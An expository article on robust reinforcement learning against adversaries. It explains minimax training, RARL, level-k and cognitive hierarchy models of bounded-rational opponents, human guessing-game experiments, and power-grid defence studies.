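# Bounded-Rationality Adversary Models in Robust Reinforcement Learning

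## Reinforcement learning against an adversary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents trained this way can be brittle. A robot controller that works well in one simulator may let the robot fall when the floor is slicker, and a driving policy may fail when someone tampers with a road sign. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that hold up under such conditions. One of its main tools is an adversary, a second agent, real or imagined, that tries to lower the first agent's reward. The agent that must withstand the adversary is called the defender, though some papers call it the protagonist, victim or hero.

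Training a defender requires choosing how capable its adversary should be. One long-standing approach assumes a worst-case adversary. Bounded-rationality models assume a weaker one that reasons only a few steps ahead or makes random mistakes. Both extend the same basic framework, in which a single agent learns without an adversary.

### A single learner

The standard model of one agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One test task in Pinto, Davidson and colleagues' *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is a simulated swimmer, a robot of three links in a viscous fluid. Its state is eight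 numbers (joint angles and velocities), its action controls the two motorised joints, and its goal is to move forward.

A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of $\pi$ starting from state $s$. The discount $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the process continues after the current step. Every MDP has at least one policy that is best from every state, and a best policy never needs to randomise, but both facts can fail when there is an adversary.

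Q-learning finds a best policy without a model of the environment. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, defined $Q(s,a)$ as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The learner keeps a table of estimates. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves one entry towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\bigr]$$

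Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table with a neural network, which makes large problems tractable, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

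Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. The learner runs its current policy, estimates for each action an advantage $\hat A$ (how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state), and shifts the policy's parameters so that high-advantage actions become more likely. Large shifts can wreck the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, guards against them with a clipped objective:

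$$\hat{\mathbb E}\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\bigr)\bigr]$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Once $\rho$ leaves the band around 1 in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping averaged −0.39. Several of the defences in later sections are built on PPO.

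### Two players with opposite goals

An MDP can include other agents only as part of the environment, and their behaviour must stay fixed. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) proposed a more general model in which each agent has its own actions and learns. The relevant case here is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. The defender picks action $a$ and the adversary picks action $o$ at the same time, the next state depends on both actions, and the adversary loses the reward $r(s,a,o)$ that the defender gains.

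If the adversary's policy $\nu$ stays fixed, the game collapses back into an MDP. One averages over the adversary's choices:

$$P_\nu(s'|s,a) = \sum_o \nu(o|s)\,P(s'|s,a,o), \qquad r_\nu(s,a) = \sum_o \nu(o|s)\,r(s,a,o)$$

Q-learning or PPO then applies unchanged, and the policy with the highest return in this MDP is the defender's best response to $\nu$. Almost all of the bounded-rationality approach depends on this step.

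When the adversary can also change its policy, "best" has no obvious meaning, since each defender policy does well against some opponents and badly against others. Game theory's usual answer is to judge every policy by its result against the opponent that hurts it most. The minimax policy is the one that does best by this test:

$$\mu^* \in \arg\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\mu,\nu)$$

where $J(\mu,\nu)$ is the defender's expected return when the defender plays $\mu$ and the adversary plays $\nu$. The formula puts the defender first: it commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the worst reply. Reversing the order gives $\min_\nu \max_\mu J(\mu,\nu)$, and in these games the two numbers coincide, so neither player loses by committing first. A pair of policies that attains this common value is a Nash equilibrium, the concept that Nash (1950) introduced in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person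 Games*: each player's policy is a best response to the other's, and neither gains by changing alone. L. S. Shapley had the zero-sum game with changing states before reinforcement learning existed. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game*, he first defined it for finitely many states and actions with some chance of ending at every step, and every such game has a value and a stationary optimal strategy for each player.

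Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example, with one state and one move. Any fixed choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it. The minimax policy plays each option a third of the time and earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of a quarter of a point per round, while the minimax policy still averages 0.

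### What the adversary controls

Papers on adversarial reinforcement learning use the one word "adversary" for three rather different things.

In the simplest case, the adversary is an opponent in the same game. Littman's test bed was a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Each of the two players can step in one of four directions or stand still, and the ball changes hands when one player walks into the other. Both players see the true state of the board.

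An adversary can also apply disturbing forces. In the swimmer task it pushes on the centre of the robot's body, and with a simulated two-legged runner it pushes on the torso and both feet. This is still a zero-sum Markov game, but the adversary takes different kinds of actions from the defender, and usually nobody expects to meet such an attacker. The pushes stand in for errors in the simulator. If the real floor has more friction than the training floor, the difference acts as an extra force at the point of contact, so a policy that copes with well-aimed pushes should cope with the real floor too.

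The third kind of adversary alters the defender's observations but not the environment itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this case in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the defender another state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$ of neighbouring states. The defender acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state depends on the true $s$. $B(s)$ is usually a small ball, in which no coordinate of the observation may change by more than a radius $\epsilon$. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this limit with road signs. Altering a speed-limit sign to show a different speed may escape notice and falls inside the ball, while altering it into a stop sign is easy to spot and falls outside.

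One player no longer sees the true state, so this is not a Markov game in the sense above, and the defender's guarantees are weaker. The strongest adversary against a fixed defender is easy to characterise, since finding it is again a single-agent problem. But Zhang and colleagues proved that randomised defender policies can beat every deterministic one, and that a policy that is best in all states at once may not exist among those that use only the current observation. In their three-state counterexample, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns zero once the adversary misreports the states. A policy that acts at random earns more, because its actions do not depend on the reported state.

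They also showed that the value a policy loses to the strongest adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities between neighbouring observations, which is a reason to train policies that react smoothly. The constant is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward, which at a discount of 0.99 is almost 20,000 times the largest reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward at that discount, so the bound is informative only for policies whose action probabilities change by about 1% or less. It is therefore more useful as motivation for the training method than as a guarantee about the trained policy.

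### Training both sides in turn

The method that most later work measures itself against is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), from the same paper by Pinto and colleagues that supplied the swimmer. It belongs to the disturbing-forces family. The defender and the adversary are both neural-network policies, and both start from random parameters. Training then alternates:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run the two policies together, collect trajectories, and improve the defender on its own reward for a set number of rounds.
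2. Freeze the defender. Collect new trajectories and improve the adversary, whose reward is the defender's with the sign reversed.
3. Repeat, hundreds of times in the harder tasks.

Each phase is ordinary single-agent training because the frozen player is part of the environment. The adversary has to keep learning because a defender trained against one fixed set of pushes may overfit to them.

If the adversary is allowed no force, the method reduces to standard reinforcement learning. As the limit on force rises, training concentrates on increasingly bad outcomes for the defender. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and the adversary can become strong enough to stop the defender from ever completing the task. So even the classic worst-case method limits the adversary's strength, though not how cleverly the adversary uses it.

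### Why weaken the adversary

One complaint against minimax training is that it gives up too much ordinary performance. Belaire and colleagues call max-min objectives robust but "extremely conservative", since they improve a policy's worst-case results but worsen its results when nobody is attacking. Littman's earlier soccer experiment showed this trade-off on a small scale. He trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning in which the minimax value of a state replaces the maximum over actions, and two used plain Q-learning. He then tested each against an opponent that moved at random and a "challenger" trained to beat it.

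| Policy | Games finished against a random mover in 100,000 steps | Games won against a random mover | Games won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random mover | 6,500 | 99.3% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another minimax-Q learner | 7,200 | 99.3% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against a random mover | 11,300 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner | 8,600 | 99.5% | 0.0% |

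The Q-learner trained against the random mover finished about 74% more games than the minimax learner with the same training partner, and won nearly all of them. It had learned to go straight for the goal against a harmless opponent, but it lost every game to its challenger. The minimax policies should break even against any opponent in a fair game, but they won less than 50% because they had not reached the optimum after a million steps.

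Littman also tested the four policies against a hand-written player with simple rules for scoring and blocking. The Q-learner that had done so well against the random mover won only 26.1% of these games, although the new opponent was not especially strong, only different from the one in training. The result is a fair warning for the whole bounded-rationality programme, because a defender benefits from an assumption about its opponent only as far as the assumption is correct.

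Robust training can also improve performance when no adversary is present. On two of the five robot tasks, the best RARL policy beat the best conventionally trained one in tests without an adversary, and Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of improvement from their robust training in a number of environments. The criticism that robust training produces conservative policies therefore holds only for particular tasks and adversary strengths.

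The other complaint is that the minimax problem is hard to solve. Minimax-Q has to solve a linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) at every learning step, even on a small grid. Pinto and colleagues point out that the computation needed by exact methods for general games grows exponentially with the number of actions. Robot joints have a continuous range of actions. With neural networks, the task becomes a search for a saddle point, a pair of policies at which neither the defender can raise its return nor the adversary lower it by changing its own policy alone. The surface being searched is neither convex nor concave. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternating scheme in RARL as a heuristic that often works in practice but has no convergence guarantee, and cites cases where it is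 unstable even in simple control problems.

Assuming a weaker adversary could ease both problems. A defender that does not have to guard against perfect play can collect rewards that a minimax policy gives up, and if the model specifies what the adversary will do, the saddle-point search reduces to solving one or more ordinary MDPs.

Economists and psychologists use "bounded rationality" for many departures from perfect decision-making, but work on adversarial training uses it for two: limited depth of reasoning and noisy choice. An adversary with limited depth, as in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, works out a best response to a simple model of the defender, perhaps a best response to that, and then stops. An adversary with noisy choice takes better actions more often than worse ones. A temperature parameter sets how often it errs, from perfect play at zero to purely random moves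 at infinity.

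## Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Behavioural game theory, the study of how people play games in practice, has two standard models of limited depth of reasoning. In the level-k model, a player expects an opponent who reasons exactly one step less, while in the cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects a mixture of opponents from every lower level.

### The two definitions

Both models need a level-0 policy for each side, $\mu_0$ for the defender and $\nu_0$ for the adversary, which stands for play without any thought about the opponent. The modeller has to choose it, and the usual choice gives every action the same probability. In the level-k model, each higher level is a best response to the level below it on the other side. With $J(\mu,\nu)$ again the defender's expected return, for every $k \ge 1$:

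$$\mu_k \in \arg\max_{\mu} J(\mu,\nu_{k-1}), \qquad \nu_k \in \arg\min_{\nu} J(\mu_{k-1},\nu)$$

A level-3 defender best-responds to a level-2 adversary, which best-responds to a level-1 defender, which best-responds to a level-0 adversary. Computing each best response is a single-agent problem because the opponent's policy is fixed. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) uses this recursion to build a library of policies, each specialised for one opponent level.

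The level-k player holds an odd belief, namely that everyone else reasons to exactly the same depth. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced it with a belief about a whole population. A fraction $f(k)$ of players does $k$ steps of reasoning, and the fractions follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

A level-k player knows the true proportions of the levels below, but does not realise that anyone reasons as far as he does or further. He therefore cuts the distribution off at $k-1$ and rescales what remains so that it sums to 1:

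$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k, \qquad g_k(h)=0 \quad \text{for } h \ge k$$

The defender at level $k$ then chooses $\mu_k$ to maximise $\sum_{h<k} g_k(h)\,J(\mu,\nu_h)$, and the adversary chooses $\nu_k$ to minimise $\sum_{h<k} g_k(h)\,J(\mu_h,\nu)$. Setting $g_k(k-1)=1$ gives the level-k model. The two models are the same at level 1, because level 0 is the only lower level.

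Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson form for two reasons. Each further step of reasoning strains working memory more, so the share of people who take it should shrink as $k$ grows, and $f(k)/f(k-1) = \tau/k$ has this property. The Poisson form also has only one parameter to estimate, $\tau$. In four of five data sets, letting the frequencies of the levels vary freely improved the log-likelihood by less than 1%.

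A guessing game shows how much the predictions of the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can differ. Each player in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, they average 50. The guesses at higher levels follow from each model's definition, with the mean level set to 1.5 in the cognitive hierarchy.

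| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, the only equilibrium of the game. The cognitive hierarchy guesses settle near 22, since a player at a high level knows that most people do not think that far. Camerer and colleagues describe the difference in terms of beliefs. As $k$ grows, cognitive hierarchy beliefs approach the true distribution of opponents, so players at levels $k$ and $k+1$ end up doing the same thing. Level-k beliefs move away from the true distribution. A level-10 player, for example, is certain of facing level-9 opponents, who hardly exist. The guess of 26.7 is also not in the level-k hierarchy. Kalanther and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Ho and others, point out that a best response to a mixture of levels can fall outside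 that hierarchy.

### What people do in guessing and matrix games

The guessing game comes from Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which entrants try to pick the faces other entrants will find prettiest. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about 13 dollars. In some groups, players tried to choose the number closest to half the group's average. In others, the target was two thirds or four thirds of the average. Each group played four rounds and saw all the chosen numbers after each round.

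In the first round of Nagel's guessing game, nobody in the one-half and two-thirds groups chose the equilibrium number, 0. The average guesses were 27 and 37, respectively. Nagel took 50 as the starting point and multiplied it by the target fraction once for each step of reasoning. Almost half the guesses in these groups were close to one or two steps, and only 6 to 10% of guesses in any treatment were at three steps or more. Reasoning further would not have helped, because the best number given the other guesses was about 13.5 in the one-half groups and about 25 in the two-thirds groups, and both belong to the second step.

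Over the four rounds the guesses fell towards 0, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps. People took those steps from the previous round's average, so their starting point fell along with the guesses. An opponent who meets the same situation repeatedly can therefore drift close to equilibrium play without reasoning more deeply, and a defender built for that opponent's first attempt may be out of date by the third.

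A single guess per person is not enough to identify level-k reasoning. Someone might instead reason that no sensible player names more than 67, so nobody should name more than 44, and so on, and then pick a number in the middle of the remaining range. This process yields the same sequence of guesses. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford that separates the two. In it, 88 subjects each played 16 different two-person guessing games without feedback, and 43 of them matched the exact predictions of one rule in at least seven games. Of these, 20 played as level 1, 12 as level 2, 3 as level 3 and 8 as equilibrium players. The results favoured repeated best responses over repeated elimination of bad numbers. However, a stricter test left 33 of the 88 unclassified,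 mostly because the analysis could not detect a pattern in their choices.

Matrix games, in which two players each make one choice and a table gives the payoffs, produced similar counts at first. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, Stahl and Wilson (1994) gave people a series of symmetric games with three options per player. According to the survey, 35 subjects fitted one type with a probability of at least 0.90, and of these 18 were level 2, 8 were level 1 and 9 were equilibrium players with some noise. In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) collected new data from a similar design and allowed for more types, including a "worldly" player who responds to an estimated mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. This time the 38 classified subjects included 17 worldly players, 9 at level 1, 6 at level 0, 5 noisy equilibrium players and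 only one at level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits, because it assumes subjects know numbers that the analysts estimated afterwards. In any case, the number of people classified as level 2 depends heavily on which other types the analyst includes in the model.

Camerer and colleagues estimated the mean number of reasoning steps, $\tau$, across many games. In 24 guessing-game data sets the estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. In 60 other games the median was 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They proposed 1.5 as a default for new games. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 1.6 for American high school students, but 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. It was also about twice as high in games with a stake of 4 dollars as in those with a stake of 1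 dollar. The default may therefore be too low for skilled attackers with something to win.

They also measured how much a player gains by forecasting the opponent's choices, which is close to the question a defender faces. For each of five data sets, they computed what a player would have earned by best-responding to a theory's forecast, with the cognitive hierarchy's mean number of steps estimated from the other four sets. They expressed the gain over people's actual earnings as a share of the largest possible gain, that of a player who knew the true distribution of choices. The cognitive hierarchy captured between 17% and 71% of this maximum, and equilibrium forecasts between −4% and 39%. The −4% came from 22 games whose equilibrium requires the players to randomise, as it does in most adversarial games, and the cognitive hierarchy captured 35% in those games.

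One of these 22 games was zero-sum. In equilibrium, the column player picks the third option 67% of the time. People picked it 83% of the time, and the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 84%. The model was much less accurate for the row player, predicting that half of all choices would go to the option people picked least often. The equilibrium prediction was worse, at two thirds.

The evidence for level-k play between strictly opposed players is mixed, however. Crawford and colleagues cite experiments by Rey-Biel suggesting that equilibrium may predict behavior better than level-k when one player's gain is the other's loss. They also report a study by Burchardi and Penczynski in which a person's estimated level in a guessing game was only weakly related to their level in hide-and-seek. A population may therefore have a fairly stable mix of levels while an individual opponent has no fixed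 level to discover. All of these subjects were volunteers playing for modest sums, and attackers in security settings may reason to quite different depths.

Laboratory experiments have not settled whether the level-k model or the cognitive hierarchy model describes people better. Crawford and colleagues found no study that clearly separated the two models' predicted decisions. In the Costa-Gomes and Crawford experiment, levels 2 and 3 of the cognitive hierarchy make the same guesses as level 2 of the level-k model. The models did differ in the information that players would need to look up before choosing, and records of subjects' lookups favoured level-k.

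### What level-0 stands for

Very few people play at level 0. In the Costa-Gomes and Crawford data, random choice described at most 11% of subjects better than their estimated type did. Crawford and colleagues therefore treat level 0 as existing only in the beliefs of higher-level players. A level-1 player uses it to model the opponent, and a level-2 player uses it to model what a level-1 opponent expects. By contrast, the Poisson distribution in the cognitive hierarchy model places actual players at level 0, 22% of the population when the mean is 1.5. Because higher levels in that model always best-respond, their mistakes also have to be counted as level-0 random choices. Camerer and colleagues note that letting all levels choose noisily would need an extra parameter and generally improved the fit only a little.

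Uniformly random level-0 play has been called a "placeholder assumption". It is convenient because it gives every action some probability, so no observed choice can make the model's likelihood zero. Nagel's data do not settle whether it is true, since her starting point of 50 could be the average of random guesses or a number that stands out, and the data fit both. For more direct evidence, Burchardi and Penczynski had pairs of people discuss a joint choice in the guessing game and recorded the conversations. More than half the subjects reasoned from a level-0 opponent. Most of these took the opponent to be uniformly random, but the others did not, although nearly all models assume that everyone has the same level 0 in mind.

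A uniformly random level-0 player explains behaviour less well in hide-and-seek games. Rubinstein and Tversky had people hide or seek among labelled places, some of which stood out. The labels did not affect the payoffs, yet subjects departed systematically from equilibrium in ways that followed the labels. Crawford and Iriberri could explain this pattern with a level-0 player who favours the conspicuous places. An attacker choosing among real targets is in a similar position, since those targets have names, reputations and visible defences.

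Work on automated attackers has to settle the same point by design:

- Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, study the defence of a small cloud network. Their level-0 attacker is a deep Q-network that learns which machines are worth attacking from its own payoffs but keeps no model of the defender. It becomes quite purposeful with training, and it still counts as level 0.
- Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider attackers who corrupt the data on which a model trains. Their level-0 player uses a null strategy, meaning that it does nothing. Ordinary adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker perturbs the inputs and nobody cleans them, then becomes a game against a level-0 defender.

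A level's number therefore means little by itself. A level-1 defender trained against random moves may behave completely differently from one trained against a competent learning attacker. Errors in the choice of level 0 also persist as the levels rise, because in the level-k chain, defenders at odd levels depend on the assumed level-0 adversary and defenders at even levels depend on the assumed level-0 defender.

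### A game with two targets

In a small example game, a defender guards target A or target B, and an adversary simultaneously strikes one of them. The defender loses nothing if the struck target is guarded. If it is unguarded, the defender loses 4 at A or 1 at B.

If the defender guards A with probability $p$, it loses an average of $4(1-p)$ from a strike at A and $p$ from a strike at B. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 0.8$, so the minimax defender guards A with probability 0.8 and loses 0.8 on average whatever the adversary does. If each side knows the other's probabilities, the defender should guard A whenever the chance of a strike there exceeds 0.2, and the adversary should strike B whenever the chance that A is guarded exceeds 0.8.

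We assume that both level-0 players choose each target with probability one half. We compute the table by applying the two rules level by level, with a Poisson mean of 2 for the cognitive hierarchy.

| Level | Level-k defender guards | Level-k adversary strikes | Cognitive hierarchy defender guards | Cognitive hierarchy adversary strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | B |
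| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | B | A | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B |

The level-k defender starts by protecting the valuable target, A. At level 3 it expects the adversary to have anticipated this and switched to B, so it guards B. At level 5 it expects the adversary to have anticipated that too, so it goes back to A. The defender's choices run A, A, B, B and repeat every four levels, so training more levels would never make the policy converge. No level of the level-k or cognitive hierarchy model could reach the minimax policy, because that policy has to randomise, while a best response to a known opponent can always be a single fixed action.

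The defender's average loss depends on which level-k adversary actually turns up:

| Defender | Level-0 adversary | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, 2 or 5 (guards A) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 3 or 4 (guards B) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimax | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A level-1 defender loses 0.5 to the level-0 adversary it expects, 0.3 less than the minimax policy would lose. It loses nothing to a level-1 adversary and at most 1, to adversaries at levels 2 and 3, which is only 0.2 more than minimax. The level-3 defender gains more when its assumption is correct, since it loses nothing to a level-2 adversary, 0.8 less than minimax. But if the adversary reasons one step less than expected, it loses 4, five times the minimax loss. In this example, overestimating the adversary therefore risks a larger loss than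 underestimating it, even though it seems more cautious.

Guarding B beats the minimax policy only if the defender is more than 80% sure that the strike will come at B, while guarding A beats it whenever the defender is more than 20% sure of a strike at A.

The choice of level 0 determines which of these gambles each level takes. Suppose the level-0 adversary strikes B nine times in ten, perhaps because B is easier to reach, and the level-0 defender stays as before. The level-k defenders at levels 1 to 5 now guard B, A, A, B and B respectively. The defenders at levels 1, 3 and 5 have switched targets, while those at levels 2 and 4 have not, because their reasoning starts from the level-0 defender, which is unchanged.

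The cognitive hierarchy defender avoids the cycle because it keeps giving weight to the less sophisticated adversaries. At level 3 its weights are 1/5 on level 0, 2/5 on level 1 and 2/5 on level 2. The level-2 adversary strikes B, but levels 0 and 1 still make the chance of a strike at A one half, so the defender guards A. At level 4 the weights are 3/19, 6/19, 6/19 and 4/19, and the chance of a strike at A is 39%. At higher levels it never falls below 33%, and guarding A stays the right choice.

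If the adversaries follow the Poisson distribution with mean 2, a defender who always guards A loses 0.66 per round on average, 0.14 less than the minimax loss. But against an adversary who notices the pattern and strikes B every time, the defender loses 0.2 more than minimax. The advantage also depends on the assumed mean. Up to a mean of about 2.8, the defender guards A at every level. With a mean of 3, which is lower than the estimate for the game theorists, the level-6 defender expects enough strikes at B to guard B instead, and so risks a loss of 4.

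## Training a defender one level at a time

In the two-target game, finding each best response took one comparison of two numbers. In a game with many states and moves, it takes a full run of reinforcement learning, so building a hierarchy of levels takes a series of runs.

### Turning the opponent into part of the environment

A Markov game with a fixed adversary policy is an ordinary MDP for the defender, and the same is true with the roles exchanged. The level-k recursion therefore also works when the two players' goals are not exact opposites. The level-$k$ adversary then maximises its own expected return against $\mu_{k-1}$, which need not be the defender's with the sign reversed. Training goes up the levels in this order:

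1. Write down the level-0 policies $\mu_0$ and $\nu_0$.
2. Freeze $\nu_0$ and train $\mu_1$ against it. Separately, freeze $\mu_0$ and train $\nu_1$.
3. Freeze $\nu_1$ and train $\mu_2$. Separately, freeze $\mu_1$ and train $\nu_2$.
4. Continue to the chosen level.

RARL also holds one player fixed while training the other, but it switches between them hundreds of times. Level-by-level training trains each policy once, against a fixed opponent, and never updates it again. The convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies to every run if the game is small enough for a table of values and both players see the full state.

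The trainer can use the frozen opponent in two ways. The simplest is to put it in the simulator and let the defender learn from what happens. The other is to average the opponent's choices into the transition probabilities and give the defender the result. Aref and colleagues did the latter in their cloud-defence game, where the level-1 defender's values satisfy

$$Q^1(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_{\nu_0}(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[u + \gamma \max_{b} Q^1(s',b)\bigr]$$

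with $u$ the defender's payoff and $P_{\nu_0}$ the transition probabilities averaged over the level-0 attacker's choices. In the last ten of 40 rounds this defender protected slightly more data than a plain deep Q-network, but the standard deviations overlapped. A small gain is what one would expect, because a plain learner facing the same attacker already samples its next states from $P_{\nu_0}$. The explicit formula mostly helps while data are scarce. The attacker was also not really fixed, as its share of random moves fell from about 66% in the first ten rounds to 8% in the last ten.

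### A power grid under attack

Lee, Wolpert and colleagues introduced this construction in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (2012) and presented it as the first level-k model of a game that unfolds over time. They wanted to predict how a human grid operator and a human intruder would behave, and did not plan to deploy the trained defender.

Their grid is a single line from a substation, past a group of customers, to a generator at the far end. The adversary has taken over the generator's reactive power $q$, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but shifts the voltage along the line. It can choose among eleven settings from $-q_{max}$ to $+q_{max}$. The defender still controls the substation voltage $V_1$, and at each of 100 steps can raise it by 0.02, lower it by 0.02 or leave it alone. Voltages are scaled so that 1 is normal. The defender wants the customers'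 voltage $V_2$ and the generator's voltage $V_3$ to stay near 1, while the adversary earns a point for every step at which $V_2$ is more than 0.05 away from 1:

$$R_D = -\left(\frac{V_2-1}{0.05}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{V_3-1}{0.05}\right)^2, \qquad R_A = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |V_2-1|>0.05\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This game is not zero-sum, because a disturbance in $V_3$ hurts the defender without helping the adversary. The defender cannot see the generator's settings and the adversary cannot see $V_1$, so each also receives a hand-designed summary of recent events. The defender's summary records whether $V_1$ and $V_3$ have been moving in the same direction, since frequent disagreement suggests that someone is manipulating the generator.

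Lee and colleagues rejected random moves as the level-0 policy for a trained operator. Their level-0 defender moves $V_1$ to bring the average of $V_2$ and $V_3$ as close to 1 as possible at the current step and ignores later steps, a sensible policy when nobody is attacking. The level-0 adversary follows a "drift-and-strike" rule. It raises $q$ by one setting per step while $V_2$ is below 1 and lowers it while $V_2$ is above 1. It makes a sudden jump in $q$ as soon as it calculates that doing so would push $V_2$ more than 0.07 away from 1.

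The circuit equations show why this works. At the average customer load they reduce to

$$V_2 \approx V_1 - 0.034 + 0.03\,q, \qquad V_3 \approx V_2 + 0.03 + 0.03\,q$$

As $q$ drifts up, both voltages rise and the level-0 defender lowers $V_1$ to compensate. Suppose $q_{max}$ is 1.2 and the defender has lowered $V_1$ to 0.98. If the adversary then jumps to $q=-1.2$, $V_2$ falls to about 0.91, and the adversary collects points while the defender raises $V_1$ again in steps of 0.02. The defender's corrections made this strike possible, because with $V_1$ at 1.02 the same jump would leave $V_2$ at about 0.95, the edge of the permitted range, and the adversary would not strike.

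The level-1 defender learned this by trial and error. Lee and colleagues trained every level with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the player actually takes next, and used a neural network to store the values. Against the drifting adversary with $q_{max}$ between 0.8 and 1.4, the defender held $V_1$ at 1.02. This slightly reduced its reward at every step, because the average voltage was too high, but it kept $V_2$ so close to 1 that the adversary could not settle on a direction to drift.

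The level-1 adversary, trained against the level-0 defender, swung $q$ from one extreme to the other. With $q_{max}$ at 0.7, a full swing moves $V_2$ by only about 0.04. The adversary gained another 0.02 by timing its swings so that the defender's corrections added to them, and it delayed a move whenever the timing slipped. The level-2 defender, trained against this adversary, learned to move $V_1$ in the opposite phase, which dampened the swings. It earned a higher reward than the level-1 defender at every adversary strength tested.

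The level-1 defender did much worse against the level-1 adversary, which it had not trained on. Its reward was hardly better than the level-0 defender's. It kept $V_2$ mostly within limits but let $V_3$ go far outside them.

The level-2 adversary performed about the same as the level-1 adversary against every defender. Lee and colleagues read this as a possible sign that the policies were approaching a fixed point. The similar performance is weak evidence for this, since a training run that failed to find a better attack would produce the same result.

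They had no human data to check the model's predictions against. They also thought the model unsuitable for players who have met before, since these players should have fairly accurate beliefs about each other and play closer to equilibrium. For longer contests, they suggested updating the level-0 policy using the opponent's past behaviour.

### How the level-0 assumption changed the defender

Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security*, kept the circuit and the drift-and-strike adversary but no longer told the defender whether it was under attack. Each episode includes the adversary with probability $p$, and otherwise nobody touches the generator. The new level-0 opponent is in effect a mixture of an attacker and no attacker.

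They trained two level-1 defenders that differed only in this assumption, one with $p=0$ and the other with $p=0.5$. Both first ran the grid for 50 one-minute steps without an adversary, and their behaviour showed no significant difference. When the adversary entered, the defender trained with $p=0$ followed the slow drift, moved $V_1$ towards the end of its range and was hit by the strikes. The defender trained with $p=0.5$ held $V_1$ roughly steady. With this defender, $V_2$ stayed within the permitted range, and $V_3$ left it for much shorter periods than under the other defender.

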